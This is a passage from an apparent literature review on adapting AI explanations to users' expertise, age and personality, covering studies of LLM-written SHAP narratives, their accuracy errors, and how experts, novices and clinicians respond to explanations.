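- The *format* can be a step-by-step list, a paragraph or bullet points.

COMPASS fills the last three gaps by estimating what users with a given profile are likely to accept. For each option it counts past acceptances and rejections and calculates

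*r* = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2).

Adding 1 and 2 stops a few early answers from having too much influence. An option's value is then

5 + 15*κr*^0.88,

where *κ* is 1 if the option suits the user's estimated state of mind, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it doesn't. The exponent gives slightly more weight to improving an unpopular option than to improving a popular one.

In the paper's demonstration, AI experts have accepted paragraphs 29 times and rejected them eight times, so *r* is 0.77 and a well-matched paragraph has a value of 16.9. After more feedback brings the totals to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the value falls to 11.3 and COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list. Later, at the end of a long working day, COMPASS estimates that the same expert's attention is low and switches to concise bullet points.

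The estimate of attention would come from a separate model trained on signals such as eye movements, heart rate or use of the system. Vázquez and colleagues assume this model is available and do not build it. The formula also rewards acceptance, which is closer to satisfaction than to understanding. If people tend to accept short, confident explanations, COMPASS will learn to produce them whether or not users understand the plan.

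Vázquez and colleagues tested part of this on 32 people: 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and four experts in finance or management. Each read an explanation suited to their profile, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and then read a second version that followed those choices. In the building-site study, AI experts' ratings of the three features rose 21 times and fell 10. Non-experts' ratings rose 16 times and fell 13, while the finance and management experts' ratings rose three times and fell seven. No comparison group received a generic second version, so the small gains could come from reading about the plan twice or from enjoying being asked what they preferred.

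### Can readers tell who a text is for?

If a language model has followed the profile it was given, a reader should be able to identify that profile from the text. Vázquez and colleagues asked five academics with a background in computer science to match 72 explanations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the three profiles, or to answer "unsure". They were right for 49.8% of the explanations of the building plan and 62.4% for a farming plan, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three profiles at random.

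The rates for individual profiles varied widely. Texts for AI experts in the farming study were easy to recognise, at 90%, but the judges recognised only 23.3% of those for non-experts, which is worse than guessing. In the building study they recognised 36.7% of the non-expert texts. (The rates for the three profiles average about 45% and 57%, a little below the overall figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

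At least two things may have made the non-expert texts hard to identify. Every prompt asked for an explanation of the Pareto front, the set of plans in which improving one goal means giving up some of another. Such an explanation sounds technical however it is worded. The 72 texts also covered every combination of profile, detail, tone and format, so half of those meant for non-experts had a "precise, technical" tone. The instructions for these texts conflicted, so a judge could reasonably mistake one for a text meant for experts. The profile changed the presentation but left the content much the same, and non-experts probably needed different content.

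The 32 people in the building study had similar trouble judging detail. Nineteen of them read a text that Gemini had written from a prompt for high detail, and 12 of those 19 described it as a summary. Tone was easier to recognize, and 26 of the 32 identified it correctly. It is hard to judge how detailed a text is without another version to compare it with, so a designer who selects "detailed" can't be sure that readers will experience the text that way.

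In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with general questions such as why leaves change colour. They had GPT-4 write answers for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Participants acting as teachers then read answers to 400 questions and guessed which level each answer was written for. Three people judged each answer, and their majority guess matched the intended level only about half the time. They took most of the answers to be for high school.

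For comparison, the researchers hand-picked existing answers to 40 questions, using simple explanations from an online forum, general web pages and academic papers. Participants matched 79% of these. The human figure comes from a tenth as many questions, and the people choosing the answers could look for texts typical of each level. The GPT-4 figure shows that asking for a level did not guarantee getting it, but it is a poor guide to how often a current model would succeed, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are much more capable.

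The texts differed in length and vocabulary, but their reading difficulty overlapped. On average, GPT-4 used 4.6 sentences for elementary school, 7.1 for high school and 8.5 for graduates, and the share of words outside the 2,000 most common rose from 43% to 55%. Average scores on the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, were 53.8, 45.5 and 34.7, so even the average elementary text was at about high-school reading level. Scores within each level had a standard deviation of more than 14. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen elementary text would be easier to read than a randomly chosen high-school text only about two times in three.

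A second experiment tested whether people learned anything from the answers. Participants at each level of education read an answer and said whether it contained a new idea and whether they could connect that idea to something they knew. If the answer was too simple, they got the one written for the next level up, and if they couldn't connect it to anything, they got the one for the level below. Joshi and colleagues used only the answers that earlier participants had placed at the right level, which should have favoured GPT-4. Even so, people with a graduate degree in physics found the graduate version informative for only 19% of the questions. Across all groups, the hand-picked answers were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms.

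GPT-4 wrote more for users with more education, whereas Wallis and Shortliffe's rules remove steps that an expert already knows. The small user study by Dwiyanti and colleagues gives some support for removing such steps. Laypeople rated SHAP charts easier to understand when text accompanied them, and easier still when the text was adapted to the setting. Subject experts saw little difference between generic and adapted text, and said they valued brevity over elaboration.

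### How simplification can change the reasons

Leaving steps out of a causal chain is fairly safe. If hyperparathyroidism leads to bone breakdown, which raises blood calcium, it is still true that hyperparathyroidism raises blood calcium. Leaving features out of a feature attribution is riskier because the attribution is a sum, and the remaining parts no longer add up to the total. In the earlier ward example, the patient's version gave only oxygen and breathing. Both statements were true, but they accounted for only 12 of the 21 points (57%) of total movement in the prediction, counting both increases and decreases. The version also left out young age, the only factor in the patient's favour.

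*NEURON* (2026) describes a system for explaining clinical predictions and uses SHAP-mass coverage to measure how much of the SHAP attribution its written explanations retain. They scored 0.942, against 1.000 for the complete SHAP output. On criteria meant to reflect what people want from an explanation, the written explanations scored 0.807 overall and the SHAP output 0.558. Omitting about 6% of the attribution seems reasonable given the large gain in clarity, provided that the missing part wouldn't have changed someone's mind.

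A system can also introduce errors when it rewords an explanation. Suppose the patient's text read, "You were picked out because you need extra oxygen, are breathing fast and are young." *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a check that would catch the errors. A language model records the rank, sign and value the text gives for each input, leaving the value blank if there is none. The system compares this record with the SHAP output and lists the mismatches. Another language model looks up the correct entries and returns instructions for a new draft. Here the system would list age as having the wrong sign, because age lowered the risk, and the wrong rank, because heart rate should be third.

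Value accuracy, sign accuracy and rank accuracy are each the share of entries that are correct. The bad text above would get two out of three for both sign and rank. It would have no score for value, because it contains no values and the usual formula leaves out blanks. A vague text can therefore look more accurate than a precise one because it has less to check. Rank accuracy can also penalize some deliberate tailoring. If a system lists first the factors that a patient can change, as XstrAI does, a checker that treats order as importance will count that order as a mistake.

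Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used these measures on a large scale. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, covering credit, job promotion, secondary school and law school, and had five language models explain them to the people concerned. Each prompt contained the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The table gives average percentage accuracy across the four datasets.

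| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

All five models copied numbers fairly well, but they differed greatly on whether an input had helped or harmed the applicant. If errors were independent, about 4% of three-reason explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would contain at least one reversed reason, compared with 64% of those from GPT-4o mini. (Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make the true shares lower.)

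Most of the sign errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call "plausible falsehoods", statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attribution. In the credit records, having no checking account surprisingly counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback every time. In the promotion records, having one to five years of experience always helped, but the same model presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. This error affected women more, who more often had one to five years of experience in these records. The model gave the right sign for the most important reason to 37% of women and 70% of men.

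All of these texts were for laypeople. Without an expert version for comparison, the study can't separate errors caused by simplifying from errors that would occur in any rewriting. But plausible falsehoods are probably most dangerous in lay explanations, because the reader has neither the SHAP values nor the knowledge to question them. They also matter most when the model has learned something unexpected, because that is when people most need an accurate account of it.

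The profile itself can introduce errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared prompts that included personal attributes such as sex, race, age or health with prompts that left them out. The prompts stated, correctly, that the decision models had never used these attributes. In the school records, changing a student's health label to "bad" raised the share of GPT-4o mini's explanations that mentioned health from 2% to 44%, and nearly half of its mentions of health wrongly claimed that health had affected the result. In the law school records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no part to 38% of explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. The statement was true, but it took up part of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important inputs when the prompt gave their race and 28.0%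 when it didn't. Removing the attributes eliminated most of these differences but not the sign errors, which came from the applicants' other details.

Quality ratings are a poor test of whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its output. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, some from SHAP or LIME values and some from the forecast and its context alone. Two language models rated the explanations based on these attributions 4.28 out of 5 on average and the others 4.24. Scores for usefulness to lay readers were practically identical. Only the score for usefulness to experts improved with attributions, from 3.78 to about 3.95. The language models were from 2024 and early 2025, and no people took part. Still, an explanation with no information about why the model made its forecast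 could be rated almost as highly. Musicco and colleagues sensibly evaluate XstrAI with separate measures for whether a text matches the attributions and whether it suits its readers. The second set includes ratings by people from each audience.

Even a text that matches its attributions perfectly may not describe the model well, because attributions simplify the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a broader test for language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer predicts what the model would do with a slightly different input, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation is faithful, the predictions should improve. On the ward, a patient who has read about oxygen and breathing could predict that their score would fall if they breathed more slowly. But the explanation, though true, would give them no way to predict that an 80-year-old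 with the same readings would probably get a higher score.

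## Do experts and novices need different explanations?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead readers, depending on what they know. Training in AI helps people read a SHAP chart, but it may also lead them to read too much into the numbers. Subject knowledge lets a doctor judge whether fast breathing is a good reason to worry, but the doctor may have noticed it before the model did. Most studies of "experts" and "novices" vary only one of these kinds of knowledge, so their findings may not apply to the other.

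### AI training and faith in numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without an AI background. Participants imagined that they were explorers stranded on another planet, relying on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. All three made exactly the same moves and differed only in the messages that appeared as they went:

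- The *reasons* robot came with a justification for each move in ordinary English.
- The *actions* robot came with a bare statement of the move, such as "I will move right".
- The *numbers* robot came with a set of unlabelled figures.

The figures were *Q-values*, estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robots had learned to make these estimates by trial and error, and they picked the move with the highest one. Suppose the display read 3.1, 0.4 and −2.0 (invented figures). A reader who knew which figure belonged to which move could tell what the robot would do next, but not that the third move led into the lava, because the robot keeps no record of what produced its estimates.

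One group was 96 undergraduates on an AI course at an American university, who had already taken exams on this kind of learning. The other was 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education. Participants ranked the three robots, without ties, on how understandable the explanations were, how confident they felt in the robot, how intelligent and how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after a failure. In the table, "level" means no statistically significant difference.

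| Ranked on | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons and actions level, then numbers |
| Confidence | Reasons, then actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then actions | All three level |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons, then actions, then numbers |
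| Second chance | Reasons, then actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, then numbers |

The reasons robot did best overall, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked it. The AI students had 2.15 times the others' odds of giving the numbers robot a higher rank, while the others had about twice the AI students' odds of giving the actions robot a higher rank. Despite these differences, a designer who could offer all three versions would have no reason to give either group anything except the reasons.

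The written comments show how each group misread the numbers. A small minority of the AI students worked out that each number stood for a move and that the robot chose the move with the highest one, and even fewer guessed what the numbers measured. Many of the others trusted the numbers anyway. They took them as a sign that this robot used an algorithm, although all three robots used the same one, and expected to be able to use them to debug the robot later. One student was sure the robot had a working algorithm but admitted having no idea what it would do next.

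People without an AI background made other mistakes. Some thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand its figures, and others assumed that numbers are precise and words are vague. They also unexpectedly used the plain statements of action to check that the robot's movements matched its messages.

A language-generation system wrote the reasons in the winning explanation, and it was designed to produce what a person might plausibly say while making the same moves. The Q-values, which participants did not like much, actually determined the moves. Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions and did not ask anyone to predict a robot's next move, so the study can't show whether either group understood the robots better with one version than with another. Besides having AI training, the students knew far more about programming than the other group and were probably more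 used to working with numbers.

### Data scientists and their own tools

Undergraduates on an AI course may have little experience with explanation tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues reported on how data scientists used two popular ones. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then watched 11 people at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so that a reader can inspect the curves directly.

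The researchers had built six problems, drawn from the interviews, into the exercise. They used a generous standard, counting a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
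| Some ages had been replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours had been sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

The researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which caused an obvious jump in predicted income at that age on the charts. One participant noticed the jump and couldn't say what caused it, but concluded that it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

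A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience gave similar results. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction. Another 16.4% were partly right, 23.4% roughly repeated the axis label, and 54.6% did not understand it. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing as the others to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants thought it was ready to deploy.

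People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. More experienced participants also had more doubts about the model and were less willing to deploy it. The correlations between experience and doubt were weak (0.17 and 0.27 in absolute value), and Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses. But one participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in income around age 38, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in explanations that the researchers had scrambled.

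This difference is among data scientists, whom designers usually treat as a uniform group. Kaur and colleagues surveyed no laypeople and did not report whether the better tool depended on experience, so their results do not show which explanation suits whom. On average, GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, so giving all data scientists clearer charts may help them most. The results also suggest that many machine-learning engineers would misread the technical detail and raw output that ProfileXAI, described earlier, gives them.

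Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of AI training may change as people gain experience. People might learn to trust numbers in a first course, then learn through years of practice how often numbers are misleading. This is only a guess, because neither study followed anyone from one stage to the next.

### Does it help to put the chart into words?

Adding text may help if many people can't read the charts. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this on 128 online participants in August 2026. Each participant saw seven explanation charts, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, once alone and once beside text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text named the type of chart, explained how to read it, interpreted the case and gave an example or analogy.

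On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26. The gains were larger for people who seldom used explanation tools. Each step up the scale of experience with such tools reduced the gain in perceived understanding by about 0.16 points. If the trend is linear, someone two steps above average would have gained almost nothing. This resembles the expertise reversal found in teaching, although there is no evidence here that the text harmed experienced users.

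A ceiling effect may be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. Frequent users of explanation tools tended to rate their understanding higher overall, and people who start near the top of a five-point scale cannot raise their ratings much. The measure of experience is also suspect. Nearly 60% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which seems implausibly high for a general online sample. Some may have been counting ordinary chatbots as explanation tools.

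Truss and colleagues asked separately about everyday use of AI, and that measure pointed the other way: frequent users gained more trust from the text than infrequent users did. So a system that sorted people by "AI experience" could reach opposite conclusions about who benefits from extra text, depending on which question it asked. (Some other experiments have found no effect of self-rated AI experience at all.)

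The increase in trust may have had little to do with understanding the chart. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where the original studies had reported them, and to present the system as supporting human decisions. In the text for the circuit board, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That was a good reason to trust the system more, whether or not they could now read a heatmap. Participants also answered no factual questions about the charts, so we don't know whether they understood them better or only felt that they did.

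Everyone read the same text, written for "non-technical users, engineers, and decision-makers." Readers' backgrounds changed how much this generic explanation affected their ratings, but the effect did not reverse between groups. This supports showing text to people who rarely see such charts, and perhaps putting it behind a button for everyone else.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared novices and experts directly, but with only 10 of each. Participants used software for training models without programming, which offered three explanations: a SHAP chart, a ranking of inputs by how much the model's performance drops when each is shuffled, and a curve showing how the predicted probability changes with one input. At least 80% of participants completed each task involving the explanations. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher, while experts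 more often complained of missing detail.

The difference in ratings was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.082), and it came from splitting people's scores at the median, which has the weaknesses discussed earlier. The trust questionnaire also had questionable reliability. Abarca and colleagues conclude that software should adapt the depth of explanations to the user's expertise. They may well be right, but their study did not test this, because both groups had the same three explanations. Novices' higher ratings could mean that the explanations suited them or that they didn't notice what was missing.

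### Subject knowledge, claimed and tested

People can easily misjudge how much they know about a subject. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) measured both what people said they knew and what they did know. Their 529 participants played a game in which three diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. In any single round, lobster earns a diner more points whatever the others order. But if everyone orders lobster, each diner gets 13.3 points, compared with 20 if everyone orders hotdogs. The other two diners were simulated, and over many rounds the best choice depends on how they respond to the player's previous order.

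Participants could move the mouse over a computer adviser called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended. Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of the points they could expect per round from each dish. The researchers varied how much error the adviser made, and whether it estimated the other diners' behaviour itself or relied on the participant's estimates.

Before playing, participants rated their familiarity with games of this kind. After some training, they took an 11-question test on the rules and strategy. People who claimed more familiarity did worse on the test (the standardised relationship was −0.30) and made slightly fewer good choices in the game. They also said they trusted the adviser more, but they followed its advice less.

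The explanation had no overall effect on how often people followed the advice. Schaffer and colleagues then divided participants into quarters by claimed familiarity. In the least familiar quarter, people followed the advice in about 40% of rounds with the explanation, compared with about 30% without it. The explanation made no significant difference to how often the other three quarters followed the advice. In the most familiar quarter, it reduced awareness of the game, meaning how accurately players could estimate the other diners' behaviour and their own.

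The result on awareness has better support than the one on advice-following. Schaffer and colleagues tested directly whether the explanation's effect on awareness depended on claimed familiarity, and found that it did. For advice-following, they report an effect in one quarter and none in the others, which doesn't establish that the quarters differed. Claimed familiarity therefore moderates the explanation's effect on awareness, and possibly its effect on advice-following. These results don't show a crossover, because the study had only one kind of explanation and the two results concern different outcomes.

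The people who claimed the least familiarity with the game knew more about it, on average, than those who claimed the most, so this finding does not show that explanations persuade actual novices. Wallis and Shortliffe's program, which relied on users' ratings of their own expertise, could easily have misjudged these players. A short test would have classified them more accurately, although Schaffer and colleagues found no direct effect of test scores on how often people followed the advice.

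### Knowing enough to check a reason

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, studied the role of subject knowledge by varying the task. In randomised experiments, they tested four common kinds of explanation on two prediction tasks. Most people have some ideas about the first, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, but none about the second, the type of tree cover in an area of forest. They judged an explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

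The effects differed considerably between the tasks. In the forest task, where people knew little, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims, so the people who know least do not always gain the most. A reason is only useful to someone who knows enough to evaluate it. For example, if a model attributes its prediction mostly to elevation, a forester can judge whether that makes sense for spruce, but most other people cannot.

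The comparison is limited because court cases and forests differ in many ways besides how much people know about them. People may care more about defendants or find one set of inputs easier to read. Subject knowledge is a plausible reason why an explanation's effect differed between the tasks, but the study does not show that the effect differs between experts and novices on the same task.

A 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who look at X-rays but have no specialist training in reading them. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) summarise it in a review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Both groups assessed X-rays with advice, which was explained by marks on the image. The doctors without radiology training diagnosed more accurately with the marks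 (p = 0.042), but radiologists showed no significant benefit (p = 0.12). The marks did not noticeably change either group's confidence in their diagnoses.

The experiment shows that the marks helped non-specialists, but it leaves open whether they helped radiologists less. These p-values do not show that the two groups responded differently. If the marks helped both groups and the estimates were about equally precise, a direct comparison would give a p-value of roughly 0.7. The experiment also offers no evidence of a crossover. It is still reasonable to think that radiologists benefit less, because they would often find the marked spot without help.

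Together with Wang and Yin's results, this suggests that explanations may help most when users have moderate knowledge of the subject. An emergency doctor knows enough to judge whether a marked patch of lung is abnormal, but might have missed it unaided. A layperson could not check the patch, and a radiologist would have less need to. None of these studies included all three kinds of reader, so the pattern needs a direct test. If it holds, giving laypeople more reasons would help little, and teaching them something about the subject might help more.

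### When the advice is wrong

Gaube and colleagues' finding concerns correct advice. A mark on an X-ray draws the eye to one place, which helps if the abnormality is there. If the model is wrong, the same mark could lead a less experienced doctor to see disease in healthy tissue or overlook a problem elsewhere. A radiologist is better able to dismiss the mark. The gain for non-specialists may therefore come with a greater risk of over-reliance.

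Schaffer and colleagues' experiment shows why measuring how often people follow advice isn't enough to judge whether such a trade is worthwhile. Their least accurate adviser recommended the best dish in only 60% of rounds, and their most accurate in 78%. If an explanation leads someone to follow the least accurate adviser in 10 more rounds, about four of those recommendations will be wrong. But participants themselves chose the best dish only 59% of the time, so the average player would have done no worse by following even that adviser. The same explanation would do harm if the player were better or the adviser worse. They did not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, so it isn't possible to say whether the least familiar players also accepted more mistakes.

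Experts can make the same mistake, because subject knowledge protects only readers who use it to assess the explanation. In a study of 41 medical practitioners that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, participants were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. Participants found counterfactuals and similar past cases easier to understand than other explanations. In earlier interviews by the same team, doctors and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

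Trust is a poor guide to what clinicians need from explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles and found 10 studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and could increase or decrease it in two, depending on the explanation. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could lower it.

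The individual studies behind these counts deserve little weight. One of the five positive studies involved 10 physicians and another did not report how many clinicians took part, while one of the three that found no effect involved two clinicians. All 10 studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. The largest positive study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more willing to trust and use a system if they found its results easy to understand. That association does not show that adding an explanation would have made them more willing. Most of the studies also treated clinicians as a single audience, so their mixed results show that the explanation matters but not that different clinicians need different explanations.

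### When clinicians ask for reasons

Recent interviews suggest that the need for an explanation varies from case to case as well as from person to person. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure, with a LIME chart of the factors behind it. One participant said they would probably open the explanation only if the model's estimate disagreed with their own, for example if it rated a patient as high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate. Wu and colleagues present this as a pattern among participants but quote only this one person in support.

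Other clinicians wanted detail because it helped them decide what to do, even when they agreed with the risk score. A participant who learned that homelessness accounted for a good part of a patient's risk could ask a social worker to help find housing. Another said that if transport problems explained half of the risk, those would be the first thing to fix. As with any feature attribution, though, fixing an influential factor may not improve the patient's health. The participant who wanted explanations only after a disagreement was not interested in how much weight each factor carried.

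Job roles seemed to matter too. Doctors and nurse practitioners, who prescribe treatment, were more often sceptical and cared more about understanding how the model had reached its estimate. Support and coordination staff started out with more trust and cared more about how the system would fit into their work with patients. These are differences in preference among a small group looking at a mock-up. The risk levels it showed were invented, so nobody had to act on a real disagreement with the model.

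Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care. They suggest that senior clinicians look at explanations mainly when the AI's output is unexpected or offers something new, while junior clinicians may need more detail because they are still learning to reason about patients. Six of the 14 said that the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was, and only two mentioned the clinician's experience as a factor.

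The quote supporting that last point came from a senior nurse, who said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Half of the participants had more than 20 years' experience, and only three had less than 10. Senior staff's views on what juniors need are useful, but they aren't evidence that juniors make better decisions with longer explanations. The interviews show a reported difference in need, but they can't show a crossover because nobody's performance was measured with different versions of the explanations.

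Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanations of the same correct alert, produced by different methods. In one case, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm came first in only one of the explanations. Most participants did not mind the disagreement as long as the alert was right, since they planned to examine the patient anyway. But several favoured explanations that matched their own way of thinking, and one senior doctor preferred a method because it fitted what he or she already believed. An explanation that better fits a doctor's reasoning can still be a less accurate account of how the model works.

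If clinicians mostly want reasons when they disagree with a model, the best default may be a short explanation with more detail available on request. Seven of Rahman and colleagues' participants asked for something like this. A system could also ask for the clinician's own estimate first, then open the full explanation automatically if that estimate differs from the model's. This would tailor the explanation to the disagreement without the system needing to know whether the user was a junior nurse or a consultant.

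The drawback is that nobody would examine cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake. In an invented example, suppose each answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. They would agree in 68% of cases, and both would be wrong in about 6% of those. Real errors are likely to overlap more, because a patient whose symptoms mislead the doctor may also have records that lead the model to a wrong answer. Novices would probably share more of the model's obvious mistakes than specialists would, so a rule that suits a consultant could leave a junior doctor without an explanation when it was most needed.

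All of these participants were staff. Those in the HIV study wanted the system to also help educate patients, but a clinician's idea of a good explanation for patients may differ from what patients would choose or understand. Patients also use the answer differently, because a doctor who disagrees with a risk score can examine the patient again, while a patient who disagrees usually has to ask the doctor.

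## Do age, gender, culture or personality predict how people use explanations?

Patients vary more in age, schooling, language and medical knowledge than the staff who treat them. Hospitals already record some of this, so tailoring explanations to it would take little extra work. Tailoring to personality would take more, because people would have to fill in a questionnaire first. Either is worthwhile only if these characteristics affect which explanation works best for someone. Most researchers have run only correlation studies, in which everyone sees the same explanation.

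### One explanation, eight characteristics

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, recruited 149 people aged 18 to 67 from mostly English-speaking countries. Participants imagined working for a social media platform that had just introduced a system for flagging toxic comments. They had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could. Each comment came with the system's verdict and a LIME explanation, which highlighted the ten most important words and gave each a weight. Participants could correct the verdict, change the weights or add words. In one example, a swear word had a weight of 0.829 towards "toxic", and no other word had more than 0.030.

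Participants then rated their trust and how well they thought they understood the system. They took a 12-question test, worth 15 points, on how it worked. The researchers compared these ratings and scores, and how actively participants had looked for mistakes, with eight characteristics: age, gender, self-rated AI experience and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

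Only age and openness, which roughly means curiosity about new ideas, predicted objective understanding, with older people and more open people scoring lower. The standardised coefficients were −0.275 for age and −0.192 for openness, so someone one standard deviation older would score 0.275 standard deviations lower. A 60-year-old would score about 2.6 points lower than a 20-year-old, on a test where the average was roughly 11 out of 15. Gender and AI experience predicted nothing. The model with age, gender and experience explained about 6% of the variance in scores, and the one with age and personality explained about 11%.

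The age result is fairly solid statistically. Eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 pairings, so one or two would probably look significant by chance, but the p-value for age was below 0.001. Its cause is less clear, because the test included questions about adjusting weights and adding words, and older participants may have had trouble with the software rather than the explanation.

The evidence for openness is weaker (p = 0.026). Nimmo and colleagues used a ten-question personality test that measures openness less reliably than longer tests do, and they suspect they may have measured something other than openness.

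They also found practically no correlation (0.014) between perceived and objective understanding, so a system could hardly have identified which of these participants needed help by asking them whether they had understood.

### Is personalisation a "rabbit hole"?

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they ask whether tailoring to fine-grained traits is a "rabbit hole". They suggest that researchers study age, gender and personality partly because recruitment platforms supply the data and earlier papers used it. They would start with bigger differences, such as those between data scientists, subject experts and regulators. They also argue that even if older people understand less, nobody knows which design would help them, and that a long questionnaire only makes sense for a system that someone will use repeatedly.

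The practical objection is stronger than the statistical one, because a correlation study reveals little about which explanation suits whom. A trait that is unrelated to people's scores may still determine which explanation suits them best. Suppose, with invented figures, that introverts and extraverts both average 11 points when shown highlighted words, but introverts average 13 and extraverts 9 when shown similar past comments. A study that used only highlighted words would miss this difference.

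The result for AI experience is also limited, because hardly anyone in the sample was an expert. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody rated their experience above 6, and 95% rated it between 1 and 4. The study therefore can't contradict Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists with more experience read charts more accurately.

A study of 149 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23, or roughly 5% of the variance, so it could also easily have missed weaker effects. But a trait that explains so little of the variance would be a poor way to sort people.

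### Better measures, similar results

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, set out to check these findings with better measures. (Their literature review cites Nimmo and colleagues as evidence that older people understand explanations better, the reverse of what that study found.) They used a 44-question personality test, an established trust questionnaire and ten questions that tested knowledge of AI. Their final sample was also 149 people, all of whom lived in the United States and had answered at least half of the AI questions correctly.

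Participants judged whether each of eight people in the 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, first without help and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart. The researchers chose cases that were ambiguous for the model, and its predictions were right for only four of the eight. On average, participants changed 34% of their answers. In 22% of cases they relied on the model inappropriately, either by giving up a right answer for the model's wrong one or by keeping a wrong answer when the model was right.

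Khadar and colleagues first used ordinary linear models to test demographics, experience and personality separately. They found no clear effects, only a borderline effect of gender on how much trust changed. When they combined all three, people who knew more about AI were slightly more confident in the machine-learning model. Each extra question they got right was associated with an increase of about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

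They then explored the data with generalised additive models, which allow curved relationships. People who did better on the AI test were less likely to rely on the model inappropriately. Conscientiousness predicted changes in confidence along a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. Personality also interacted with experience. For example, the relationship between neuroticism and changes in trust depended on how many hours people had spent using machine-learning tools.

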